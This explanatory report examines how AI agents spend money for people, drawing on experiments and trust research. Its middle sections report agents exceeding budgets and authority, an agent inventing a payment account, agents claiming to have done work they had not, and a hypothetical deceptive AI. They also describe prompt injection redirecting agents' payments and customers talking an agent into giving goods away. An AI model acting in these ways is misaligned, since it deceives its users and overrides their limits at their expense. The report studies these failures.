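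One AI model may make decisions for millions of people, so its peculiarities can affect far more people than a human broker's. Imagine 10,000 coffee shop owners whose agents each spend $100 too much or too little. If the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, most of them cancel out, and total spending will typically be wrong by about $10,000. If all the agents run on one model that overspends in the same way, the total will be $1 million too high. Hadfield and Koh add that shared mistakes can distort prices, because sellers would be responding to the agents' errors as well as to what customers want. An advantage of copying is that the principal can learn a good deal about the other copies by testing one, at least until the provider changes the model, whereas testing one human broker reveals little about the next.

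### When the principal does not know the bias

The $700 cap was right only because the owner knew that the agent would overspend by $300. In practice she would rarely know this, and the provider might not either. If the agent has no bias, the same cap leads to a loss of 0.009, while free delegation would lead to none. If the agent overspends by $500, the loss under the cap is 0.101, and she would have done better to decide alone. Without any cap, the loss from that agent would have been 0.250. In this example, at least, being too suspicious leads to a much smaller loss than being too trusting.

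He and colleagues study a principal who knows only the largest bias her agent could have. They prove that she gets the best worst-case guarantee by using the rule that would be right if the agent had that bias. She must also know that the agent never prefers to spend too little. A provider that pushes expensive campaigns would fit this assumption, but one that sometimes pushes its own cheap advertising space would not.

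Their main result also drops the assumption that she knows how likely each sum is to be the right one. If the bias is no more than half of the possible range, no fixed set of permitted amounts, including a cap, can guarantee a loss below b², but a partly random rule can. For a bias of $300, their formula gives a standard budget of about $285 that is always available. Amounts between that and about $315 are always forbidden, and the agent sometimes gets access to a higher range with randomly chosen limits. The gap stops the agent from spending slightly more than the standard budget every time. This rule reduces the worst-case loss only from 0.090 to about 0.081, so a coffee shop owner probably wouldn't bother. But firms do something similar when they fund routine spending automatically and demand a strong case before a major expansion.

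An agent might also be working entirely against the principal. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies this with a medical example, though the paper presents its model as applying more broadly. A treatment helps 40% of patients, but nobody knows which ones. Treating a patient has a payoff of 1 if they need it and −1 if they don't, so without more information doctors do best by treating nobody, for a payoff of 0. An AI then learns a new fact that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. An honest AI might correctly report that the smaller group needs treatment, for an average payoff of 0.4. A hostile one might falsely report that two-thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller group need it, which would lead the doctors to treat exactly the wrong 60%, for an average payoff of −0.6. The doctors couldn't detect the lie by checking the report against the known total,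 because it still implies that 40% of all patients need treatment.

In this model, the only protection is to limit how many patients the AI can affect. If a quarter of patients need treatment and the AI's information separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause at most 1% to be treated wrongly. Letting it affect more patients increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm. Similarly, a company unsure about a purchasing agent could let it choose suppliers for a few small orders, which would limit the company's losses even if the company knew nothing about the agent's bias.

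Whether to delegate also depends on how much the principal wants to hand over. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that being willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent requires its values to be almost identical to the principal's. Most principals don't need to delegate that much. The paper also shows that a capable agent with somewhat different values can be worth more than a perfectly loyal one with access to fewer options. For example, a company might reasonably prefer an agent that searches four hundred suppliers and slightly favours some of them to an entirely loyal clerk who only has time to call three.

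Other assumptions in the spending example are easier to correct. An error in one direction can be worse than an equal error in the other. For example, paying a tax bill $300 short may bring a penalty, while overpaying it by $300 usually leads to a refund. The agent may also make random errors in addition to its bias. If these have variance σ² and are unrelated to the right sum, free delegation loses b² + σ², so even an unbiased agent is no better than the owner's guess of $500 if its errors are typically about $289. A user could estimate the bias and the variance by testing the agent on purchases whose right answers are already known, as researchers have begun to do.

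A cap also limits only how much the agent spends. A lower cap on the family's $5,000 holiday would not have got the flights booked for the right weekend, and it might have led the agent to choose a hotel even further from the beach.

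## How well do AI agents decide with other people's money?

AI agents tested in 2025 could usually follow a simple shopping instruction, and some came close to the best possible purchase when someone else had narrowed the options. But they also favoured products in certain places on the page, took the first offer that arrived and gave stock away to customers who argued well. They failed in four ways: they misread instructions, had systematic biases, were manipulated or out-bargained by the other side, and exceeded their authority.

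The shopping and negotiation results below all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, most of which developers have since replaced. Newer models usually made fewer mistakes than older ones in the same test, but not always, so the exact error rates are a poor guide to agents in late 2026.

### Following the instruction

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. The agent looked at a screenshot of eight listings in two rows of four and put one in the basket. The products ranged from toothpaste to washing machines. In some trials, the instructions specified a budget, a colour or a brand, and only one listing qualified. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely chose the wrong listing in these trials, while older models made more mistakes.

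In practice, an agent often has to find out whether a seller meets the buyer's conditions. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market where every buyer and seller had an agent. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. If a customer wanted empanadas and free parking, for example, the customer's agent searched for restaurants, asked their agents about parking and prices, and paid for one of the offers it received.

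The researchers calculated each customer's gain as V × F − P. V is the order's value to the customer, which they set at twice the average price. F is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and P is the price paid. If the average price is $10, a suitable meal for $9 gives a gain of $11. A $7 meal at a restaurant without parking gives a loss of $7 if the customer required parking. This is harsh for a meal, which the customer could still eat, but it would be about right for a flight on the wrong weekend.

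When given the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest total gain possible. Agents did worse when they had to write their own search queries. Even then, the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did better than a simple rule that ignores parking and other amenities and buys from the cheapest business with the right menu.

No test of this kind can catch a requirement the user never mentioned. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and after that nobody could intervene. When one employee collected his purchases, he found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

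This was probably one of the gaps that Shahidi and colleagues expect to remain even as agents misread fewer instructions. The agent had judged the man's taste very accurately, but few people would think to mention in a short interview that they don't want a second snowboard.

### Biases in choice

Allouah and colleagues also gave agents choices that required no knowledge of the user. In one test, the listings were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper one more than 63% of the time, and GPT-4o 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 failed about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. In another test, one listing had a customer rating 0.1 higher than the rest. GPT-4o failed to choose it in 71.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7%, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. These mistakes would cost a user little, and agents made fewer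 of them when the differences were larger.

Position on the page had a much larger effect. To measure it, the researchers created 500 scenarios for each kind of product, shuffling the listings and randomly changing their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard statistical model of choice. It gives each product a score, U, and the chance that the agent picks product j is:

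e^(Uⱼ) / (e^(U₁) + … + e^(U₈))

When Claude Sonnet 4 is choosing, a seller whose product moves from the bottom row to the top could charge about 2.1 times as much and keep the same chance of a sale. The move adds 1.224 to the product's score, while multiplying its price by m subtracts 1.623 × ln(m), so the two effects cancel when m = e^(1.224/1.623). The figure for GPT-4.1 is similar, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash the seller could raise the price by only about 17%.

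Labels and ratings also changed what the agents bought. The table shows what would happen to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

A user might be glad that an agent discounts advertising, but its response to the platform's "Overall Pick" endorsement is more worrying. Such a label can be good evidence of quality in a real shop, but here the researchers had assigned it at random. A platform could easily use the label to steer agents towards its most profitable products.

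Users can't do much about the position bias. Telling the agent to ignore position barely reduced it, and it remained when the agent received a plain text list instead of a web page. The bias also varied by model. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left-hand column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle two. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the bias switched from the bottom row to the top, so a user who had carefully tested the preview version would have had to start again. By contrast, the coffee shop owner in the last section could in principle have measured the agent's bias, because it always pointed the same way.

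In the Microsoft market, the order in which offers arrived mattered even more. Agents chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some conditions. Taking the first offer doesn't hurt the customer if the later ones are no better, but when they are better, it rewards businesses for answering quickly rather than for charging less or cooking better food.

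More options also led to worse choices. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted them all, but this did not improve its results. The purchasing agent in the last section searches four hundred suppliers where a clerk calls three, but this is an advantage only if the agent can still choose well among so many.

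### Bargaining with another agent

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle with one another over 50 products, including cars, electronics and homes. The buyer's agent and the seller's agent both knew the retail price. The seller's agent also knew an estimated wholesale price, below which it should not sell, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Each pair bargained over every product at five budget levels, from 20% below the wholesale price to 20% above the retail price.

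Stronger models got better deals. When DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer instead, the discount fell to 3.0% and the buyer paid about 2% more. GPT-3.5 lost much more as a seller, receiving 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 had from the same buyer. These comparisons use only the 39 negotiations that every pair completed. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so homes dominate the totals and the percentages are a poor guide to what an agent would pay for a phone.

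The buyer's budget affected the price even when it was high enough not to limit the purchase. Agents with generous budgets tended to accept any price they could afford, and their average discount was up to nine percentage points smaller than with tight budgets. Some also told the seller their budget early, although their instructions discouraged it. Sellers then raised their price towards that figure, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and the two Qwen models sometimes paid more than the listed price. In the coffee shop example, the cap limited what the agent could spend without changing what it tried to do, but with these agents, a user who set the limit well above the expected price to be safe could end up paying more.

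*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart has deployed agents from Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. A firm of that size can test different models and compare the prices they get. A small supplier with a single contract has less chance to learn whether its agent negotiates well.

### Manipulation

Sellers can influence an agent without saying anything false. Allouah and colleagues gave an AI the sales shares of eight competing products and asked it to improve the description of one of them without inventing features. They ran the same 200 trials with the old description and with the new one. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was buying, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In three-quarters of the cases the change was not statistically significant, but one phone case gained 23.6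 points. The phone case itself had not changed, though a clearer description can help a buyer.

Bansal and colleagues had some businesses in their simulated market claim fake awards, invent satisfied customers or warn of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, hiding commands in ordinary text so that an agent would mistake them for its own instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected, and GPT-4.1 resisted most attempts. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. The difference between models suggests that developers can make agents much harder to fool, although real thieves have more reason to keep trying than the simulated businesses did.

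Customers can also exploit an agent that sells. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's office under the name Claudius, and the shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order harmful items. But customers talked it into discounts and free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It also made up a payment account and, for a time, told customers to send money there.

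The shop did better with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic had also given Claudius better tools, such as a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, and a procedure that made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. Because all this changed at around the same time, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the models.

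Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system. According to their account, republished by To Vima, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that the reporters had talked it into buying for "marketing purposes". FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) describes how Claudius cut every price to zero after one journalist cited an obviously fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging. The reporters were trying to break the system, so ordinary customers would probably have done less damage.

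Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led Claudius to treat customers as a kind friend would. That may be desirable when an agent deals with its own user, but a shop's agent also deals with people who want its owner's money, and it needs to be less obliging to them.

### Exceeding authority

An agent exceeds its authority when it does something the user has not allowed, even if the result turns out well. Zhu and colleagues tested a simple case, in which a buyer's agent was told to reject any deal above its budget. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded the budget in 11.8% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 2.2% and GPT-4o-mini in 0.4%. OpenAI's o3, the best negotiator overall, exceeded it in 2.7%, so bargaining skill did not guarantee that an agent would stay within its budget. Every violation occurred when the budget was below the retail price.

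A payment token capped at the budget would have blocked those purchases. Other unauthorised acts involve no immediate payment. After an employee reported thefts from the office shop, Claudius offered to hire him as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to employ anyone, and the offer was below California's minimum wage. Another time, it was ready to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions, a kind of contract that a 1958 US law prohibits. Employees pointed out the problem each time, and the agents backed down.

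Anthropic had already given Claudius a supervisor, a second agent called Seymour Cash that acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% after Seymour Cash arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and was enthusiastic about the onion proposal. A second agent is a poor check if it is likely to make the same mistakes as the first, and Anthropic notes that these two ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same weaknesses.

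*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) studies when a shopping agent may buy without asking, and includes a supervisor with a narrower job than Seymour Cash, which had sales targets to pursue. The shopping agent can recommend a product, shortlist it, put it in the basket, go to the checkout or buy it. Its instructions tell it to complete the purchase and not to disturb the user unless necessary. The supervisor, a cheaper model, sees only the product information and the shopper's stated concern. If it finds that these don't justify a purchase, the agent can at most ask the user to confirm. The supervisor never sees the instruction to complete the purchase, so that instruction cannot influence it.

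More recent evidence comes mainly from programming. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They identified 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way the user did not expect. Some agents went beyond the request or took serious steps without approval, and others claimed to have done things they had not. People are more likely to write about frustrating experiences, so the posts can't show how often agents fail. Mittal and colleagues also cite research by Pochampally and colleagues, in which users often regretted delegating a task when the agent overstepped its authority, even if the agent succeeded.

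### Compared with people

None of these experiments had people do the same tasks under the same conditions, so it is hard to say whether an agent decides better than the person it replaces. Allouah and colleagues compare the two indirectly. In their shop, a 1% price rise reduced the chance of a sale by roughly 1.6% to 2.2%, depending on the model, which is close to earlier estimates for human shoppers. People also favour products that are endorsed or near the top of a page, so an agent's biases are not necessarily worse than its user's. In the Microsoft market, GPT-4.1 did so well with a good shortlist that a person could hardly have done better.

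Shahidi and colleagues cite a large study by Jabarian and Henkel in which job seekers could have better outcomes when an AI interviewed them rather than a person. Interviewing requires judgement about what to ask, though it is different from spending someone's money.

Project Deal gives the best evidence that agents can do a whole job to their users' satisfaction. The agents had more than 500 items to trade and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, all without human help. Participants rated the deals about 4 on average, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The participants were volunteers employed by Anthropic, which made the agents, and each had received $100 to spend, so other people might be less enthusiastic.

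### Whether users could tell

Anthropic also used Project Deal to test whether people notice when they have a worse agent. It ran four versions of the market at once, and only one led to real exchanges. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and nobody knew who had which model.

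Opus got better prices than Haiku. It sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying, which are large differences given the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer and seller traded the same broken bicycle for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic had allowed for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

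Participants didn't seem to notice. Their average fairness rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Anthropic also asked everyone to rank their results from all four versions. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

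Those who preferred Haiku's results may have liked the goods more and cared little about a few dollars, so they were not necessarily mistaken. But they could at least compare the two sets of results, while ordinary users see only what their own agent achieved. If an agent paid 2% too much for a $30,000 car, the buyer would lose $600 and could not tell from the receipt.

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, who thought the most serious failures were also the hardest to notice. Users who had never experienced a particular failure rated it as harder to notice than users who had. They were responding to descriptions of failures, so their answers don't measure how many real failures they had missed.

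## How do people come to trust an agent with money?

People can come to depend on an agent because they have evidence that it decides well, from its record, its explanations or their own experience of steering it. They can also depend on it because someone protects them if it decides badly, by refunding the loss, guaranteeing the result or supervising the agent. Protection matters a lot with AI agents because users find the agents' decisions hard to judge. Participants in Project Deal, for example, rated a weaker model's bargains as highly as a stronger one's.

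Suppose an agent saves its user $20 worth of time when it gets a booking right and costs $780 when it gets one wrong. If it makes a mistake in a share q of bookings, delegation pays when 20(1 − q) is more than 780q, or when q is below 2.5%. If the provider refunds $400 of each mistake, the limit rises to 5%. The user can then reasonably rely on an agent that makes twice as many mistakes, even though the agent itself has not improved. An increase in use is therefore weak evidence that people think better of the agent. Supervision can also reduce the losses, but the time spent checking reduces the $20 saving.

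### Calibrated trust

Research on trust in machines began long before AI agents, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes two ways trust can be badly calibrated. Overtrust exceeds the machine's abilities, and distrust falls short of them.

The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system too much and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

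Two further terms describe how finely people adjust their trust. Resolution is how much trust changes when an agent's ability changes. Someone has poor resolution if they trust an agent that errs in 20% of purchases about as much as one that errs in 1%. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function. A user with good specificity might let an agent reorder printer ink but not choose a pension.

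Lee and See also distinguish between information about a machine's performance, its process and its purpose. A shopping agent's record of past purchases mainly shows its performance. The user can learn little from it about the agent's purpose, such as whether the provider earns a commission from certain sellers.

Explanations should help people understand an agent's process, but they can persuade people without informing them. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim and colleagues found the same with language models in 2025. People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. An agent that says it chose a hotel "for its great location" gives the family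 nothing to check, while a map and a list of the rejected hotels would let them see that the beach is forty minutes away.

### Why investors pay managers they trust

American mutual funds have trailed passive investments by about 0.67 percentage points a year after fees, yet people still hire managers. In *Money Doctors*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) argue that many investors are too anxious to take risks alone and would otherwise leave their money in the bank. They compare managers to doctors, whom patients trust even when the advice is routine. In their theory, trust makes the same investment feel less risky, and it comes from personal relationships, familiarity, advertising and what they call "schmoozing" rather than from past performance.

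They assume that an investor values expected wealth minus (a/2) times its variance, where a is the investor's anxiety with a particular manager. If shares return R more than the bank on average, with variance V, and the manager charges a fee f, the investor does best to put this share of their savings into them:

x = (R − f)/(aV)

Suppose someone with $10,000 is choosing between two managers who would buy exactly the same shares. On average, the shares return 6 percentage points more than the bank, with a variance of 0.04, so returns typically differ from the average by about 20 percentage points. The investor's anxiety is 2 with the manager they trust more and 3.125 with the other.

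If the less trusted manager charges nothing, the investor puts $4,800 into shares and expects to earn $288 a year more than the bank would pay. If the trusted manager charges 1.2%, the investor puts in $6,000 and expects the same $288 gain after a $72 fee, but takes a quarter more risk. Under the formula, the two arrangements are equally good for the investor, so the trusted manager could charge anything up to 1.2% and keep the client, even with a free competitor.

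Whether the client has made a mistake depends on the alternative. The client pays for peace of mind when they could have used the free manager, but is much better off on average than if they had left everything in the bank. Gennaioli and colleagues conclude that trust benefits investors whose expectations are accurate. But when clients wrongly believe that a fashionable investment will do well, as many did with internet stocks in the late 1990s, the manager earns more by selling it to them than by talking them out of it.

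In *Trust and Delegated Investing*, Weber, Germann and Loos tested part of this theory in a laboratory. Participants first played a trust game, and the researchers used the amount a player returned as a measure of trustworthiness. Participants then took substantially more risk when investing through a more trustworthy manager, even when that manager charged more. The game measured fairness with another person's money rather than skill at investing it.

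Nobody has shown that AI agents can charge for trust in this way, but familiarity and advertising might lead people to trust them too. Someone who has asked a chatbot for recipes for two years may feel comfortable letting it choose their insurance, although the recipes are little evidence that it can choose well. A friendly manner may even be a bad sign. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites research in which training language models to be warmer made them less reliable and more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

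### When people abandon algorithms and when they prefer them

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than a human. In several of their experiments, participants had to forecast how well MBA students would do from their applications. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how far off they were. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. They seemed to forgive human mistakes more easily, partly because they expected people to learn from them.

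In a 2018 study, the same researchers asked participants to predict students' test scores and let them choose to use a model that was imperfect but better than they were. Many more chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, even by only two percentile points, and allowing larger adjustments made little difference. Participants who could adjust the forecasts also made better predictions, because more of them used the model. They seemed to want some control but not necessarily much, which suggests that an approval button could make people more willing to use an agent even if they rarely reject what it proposes.

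Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite preference in 2019 and called it "algorithm appreciation". Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise it. The researchers measured how much weight people gave the advice:

(final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate)

The weight people give to advice can be measured by how far they move toward it from their first guess. If someone guesses 160 pounds, hears 180 and settles on 170, the weight is 0.5. People gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary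 participants did, which made them less accurate.

In *Algorithm Aversion in Delegated Investing*, Maximilian Germann and Christoph Merkle then tested this with investment decisions. Participants tied their pay to a human fund manager or an investment algorithm and saw the returns along the way. They cared about the returns but had no strong preference for the human or the algorithm, and after a bad result they did not lose confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human manager. They also could not separate skill from luck.

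These results conflict less than they seem to. Logg and colleagues' participants generally took the advice without first seeing the algorithm fail, while Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion among people who had just seen an algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst's participants also had to stake their pay on one forecaster or the other, which is closer to delegation than taking advice is, because a person can give advice a weight of 0.5 and still keep the decision.

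The kind of feedback may explain why investors behaved differently again. A model's mistake is obvious when it predicts that a student will come near the top of the class and the student comes near the bottom. It is harder to tell whether a fund's 4% loss is the manager's mistake, because the whole market may have fallen, in which case a human manager would probably have lost money too. The task also matters. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites evidence that people rely less on algorithms for tasks they consider subjective. Investors can agree that a higher return is better, whereas a family may not agree about what makes a good hotel.

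All of these experiments used forecasts, estimates or investment returns, and none tested an AI agent that could search, negotiate and buy. If the pattern carries over, people may be willing to try a shopping agent but abandon it after one ridiculous purchase, while continuing to use one that overpays a little every time.

### Robo-advisers and coding agents

Outside the laboratory, people choose whether to use a tool, so it is harder to tell what effect trust has had. Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi studied an automated portfolio tool at an Indian brokerage in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019). The tool worked out a better-balanced portfolio for each client, who then decided whether to make the trades, so it was closer to an adviser than to a delegate.

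Before they adopted the tool, adopters had more money invested, traded more and earned better risk-adjusted returns than other clients. The benefits depended on how many stocks they already held. Those with fewer than five became better diversified, and their portfolios did better. Those with more than ten traded more after adopting the tool, but their average performance did not improve. The tool reduced some common mistakes for all adopters, such as chasing recent winners. Adopters also kept monitoring their accounts, logging in more often than before.

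The largest set of data on AI agents in use comes from Anthropic, which sells one, and mostly covers coding. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the figure was more than 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as users steadily gaining trust, but some of the rise may have occurred because people whom the agent had disappointed were less likely to reach 750 sessions.

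Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This fits a shift from approving each step to intervening when something looked wrong. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), users still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. These figures describe an older version of the product, since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August an automated check would replace step-by-step approval by default on most subscription plans.

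Programmers have good reasons to give an agent freedom, since they can often test whether the code works and restore the old version if it doesn't. A shopper can't run a similar test to see whether another seller would have charged less, and an airline may not take back a ticket the agent bought.

Pochampally (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, found that this difference matters to users too. Twenty students carried out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, and rated each task on five-point scales. They allowed the agent a lot of freedom when it gave advice or when little was at stake. A task involving email had the lowest trust rating (3.10) and the highest rating for wanting to approve the agent's actions (4.65). A task with higher stakes but an easily verified result did not produce the same reaction. The students seem to have worried that other people would see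 the email and that nobody could take it back. A nonrefundable booking has both features. Twenty students are too few for a reliable estimate, but they adjusted their trust to the task, which is what Lee and See mean by specificity.

### What people want to hand over

The survey in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* covers many more activities, but its respondents judged imagined agents. Between April and July 2026, 289 American adults who had used AI each considered nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. They rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

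| Area | Average | Wanted AI to do all of it | Wanted AI to do none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0% | 18.7% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 10.0% | 31.8% |
| All nine areas | 2.06 | 15.0% | 16.0% |

Travel had the highest average of the nine areas. Personal finance was close to the overall average, but had more answers than usual at both extremes. People were also more worried about privacy in finance than in most other areas. Yet privacy concerns did not predict how much of a task people wanted to automate once the researchers controlled for other factors.

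Trust in the AI predicted desired automation much better than expected savings did. Each additional point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with an increase of about 0.47 in desired automation, compared with only 0.07 for each additional point of expected savings. This doesn't show that trust causes people to delegate, because someone who likes the idea of an agent may rate both trust and desired automation highly. Averaged over all the scenarios, people trusted an AI agent less (3.02) than a human worker (3.41) or a human and an AI working together (3.43).

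People who trusted the AI more were more likely to say they would pay for it, but among those who would pay, trust did not predict how much. The median offer was $10 for a single use or $5 a month. This is at most weak evidence against *Money Doctors*, in which trust raises the fee a manager can charge. The survey did not ask people to choose between two competing agents, as investors choose between managers in the theory, and nobody had to spend any money.

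Respondents who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should work. In 48% of the usable answers they wanted it to act or produce the result itself, in 66% they wanted help or collaboration, and in about a quarter they wanted both. One person wanted an agent to arrange appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The paper emphasises this wish to keep the final say, but respondents explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of the answers. The others may have taken that right for granted or not cared about it.

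The respondents were probably more comfortable with AI than typical Americans. About 62% had a positive attitude towards it and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. They were also describing what they would want from a system that could do the whole task, so their answers do not show how much they would trust a real agent that makes mistakes.

### What a clean record proves

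People can learn from experience how much to trust an agent only if they find out about its mistakes. Suppose a user starts with no idea how often an agent errs and treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n purchases without a mistake, the user's best estimate of the error rate is 1/(n + 2), which is about 1% after 100 purchases. In the booking example, delegating without refunds is worthwhile if the error rate is below 2.5%, so the user would reasonably keep delegating.

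If the user notices only one mistake in four, a hundred purchases without a complaint suggest a rate of noticeable mistakes of about 1% and a total rate of about 4%, which is too high for delegation to be worthwhile. A user who assumes that they would have noticed every mistake will underestimate the total rate by a factor of four, and will grow more confident with every purchase that seems to have gone well. If an agent makes an average of two mistakes per 100 purchases and the user notices a quarter of them, there is still about a 61% chance that the user will notice none in 100 purchases.

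The refund doesn't solve this problem, because people don't claim for mistakes they haven't noticed. With a $400 refund on every mistake, the user could accept an error rate of up to 5%. If the user claims for only a quarter of the mistakes, the average refund falls to $100 per mistake and the acceptable error rate falls to about 2.9%, so delegation again loses money at an error rate of 4%. This assumes that hidden mistakes cost as much as obvious ones. They may cost less, but Mittal and colleagues' respondents rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice.

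Delayed outcomes cause similar trouble. Someone whose agent picks a home insurance policy may learn that it excludes floods only after a flood six years later. By then the agent may have renewed the policy five times, and each renewal would have looked like another success.

Even when results arrive quickly, luck can hide the quality of the decisions. Suppose a fund manager beats the market by an average of one percentage point a year, but the margin in a single year is typically five points above or below that. By the usual statistical standard, it would take about 100 years of returns to distinguish this manager from one with no skill. The investors in Germann and Merkle's experiment could not separate skill from luck, and more attention would not have helped them do so.

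People may also become more lenient over time, whatever the agent does. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that programmers who reviewed code from more than one AI agent came to approve about nine percentage points more of it. The increases were similar for three different agents, but the comparison included few reviewers.

Users learn about the failures that get in their way. Mittal and colleagues found that one of the failures people had encountered most often was an agent that kept running without making progress, which anyone waiting for a result will notice. The fewest people had encountered the exposure of sensitive information. This may well be rarer, but users may also fail to notice it, because when an agent tells a seller how much its user can afford, the user sees only the price.

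## Does delegating a decision reduce the delegator's moral responsibility?

People who delegate a selfish or difficult decision often feel less responsible for the result, and others often blame them less. Neither fact shows that they are less responsible. A manager who gets an employee to spread lies about a rival may feel little guilt and escape criticism, yet deserve as much blame as if he had spread the lies himself.

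Experiments can measure how delegators feel and how much others blame them, but whether delegators are less responsible is a question for moral argument. The best-known argument that the answer is different when the decision is delegated to a machine is more than twenty years old.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn will cause some harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

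1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. For some of what a learning machine does, neither its user nor its maker had that control or could have predicted the result.
3. The machine itself is not a fitting target of blame.
4. So nobody is responsible for those outcomes.

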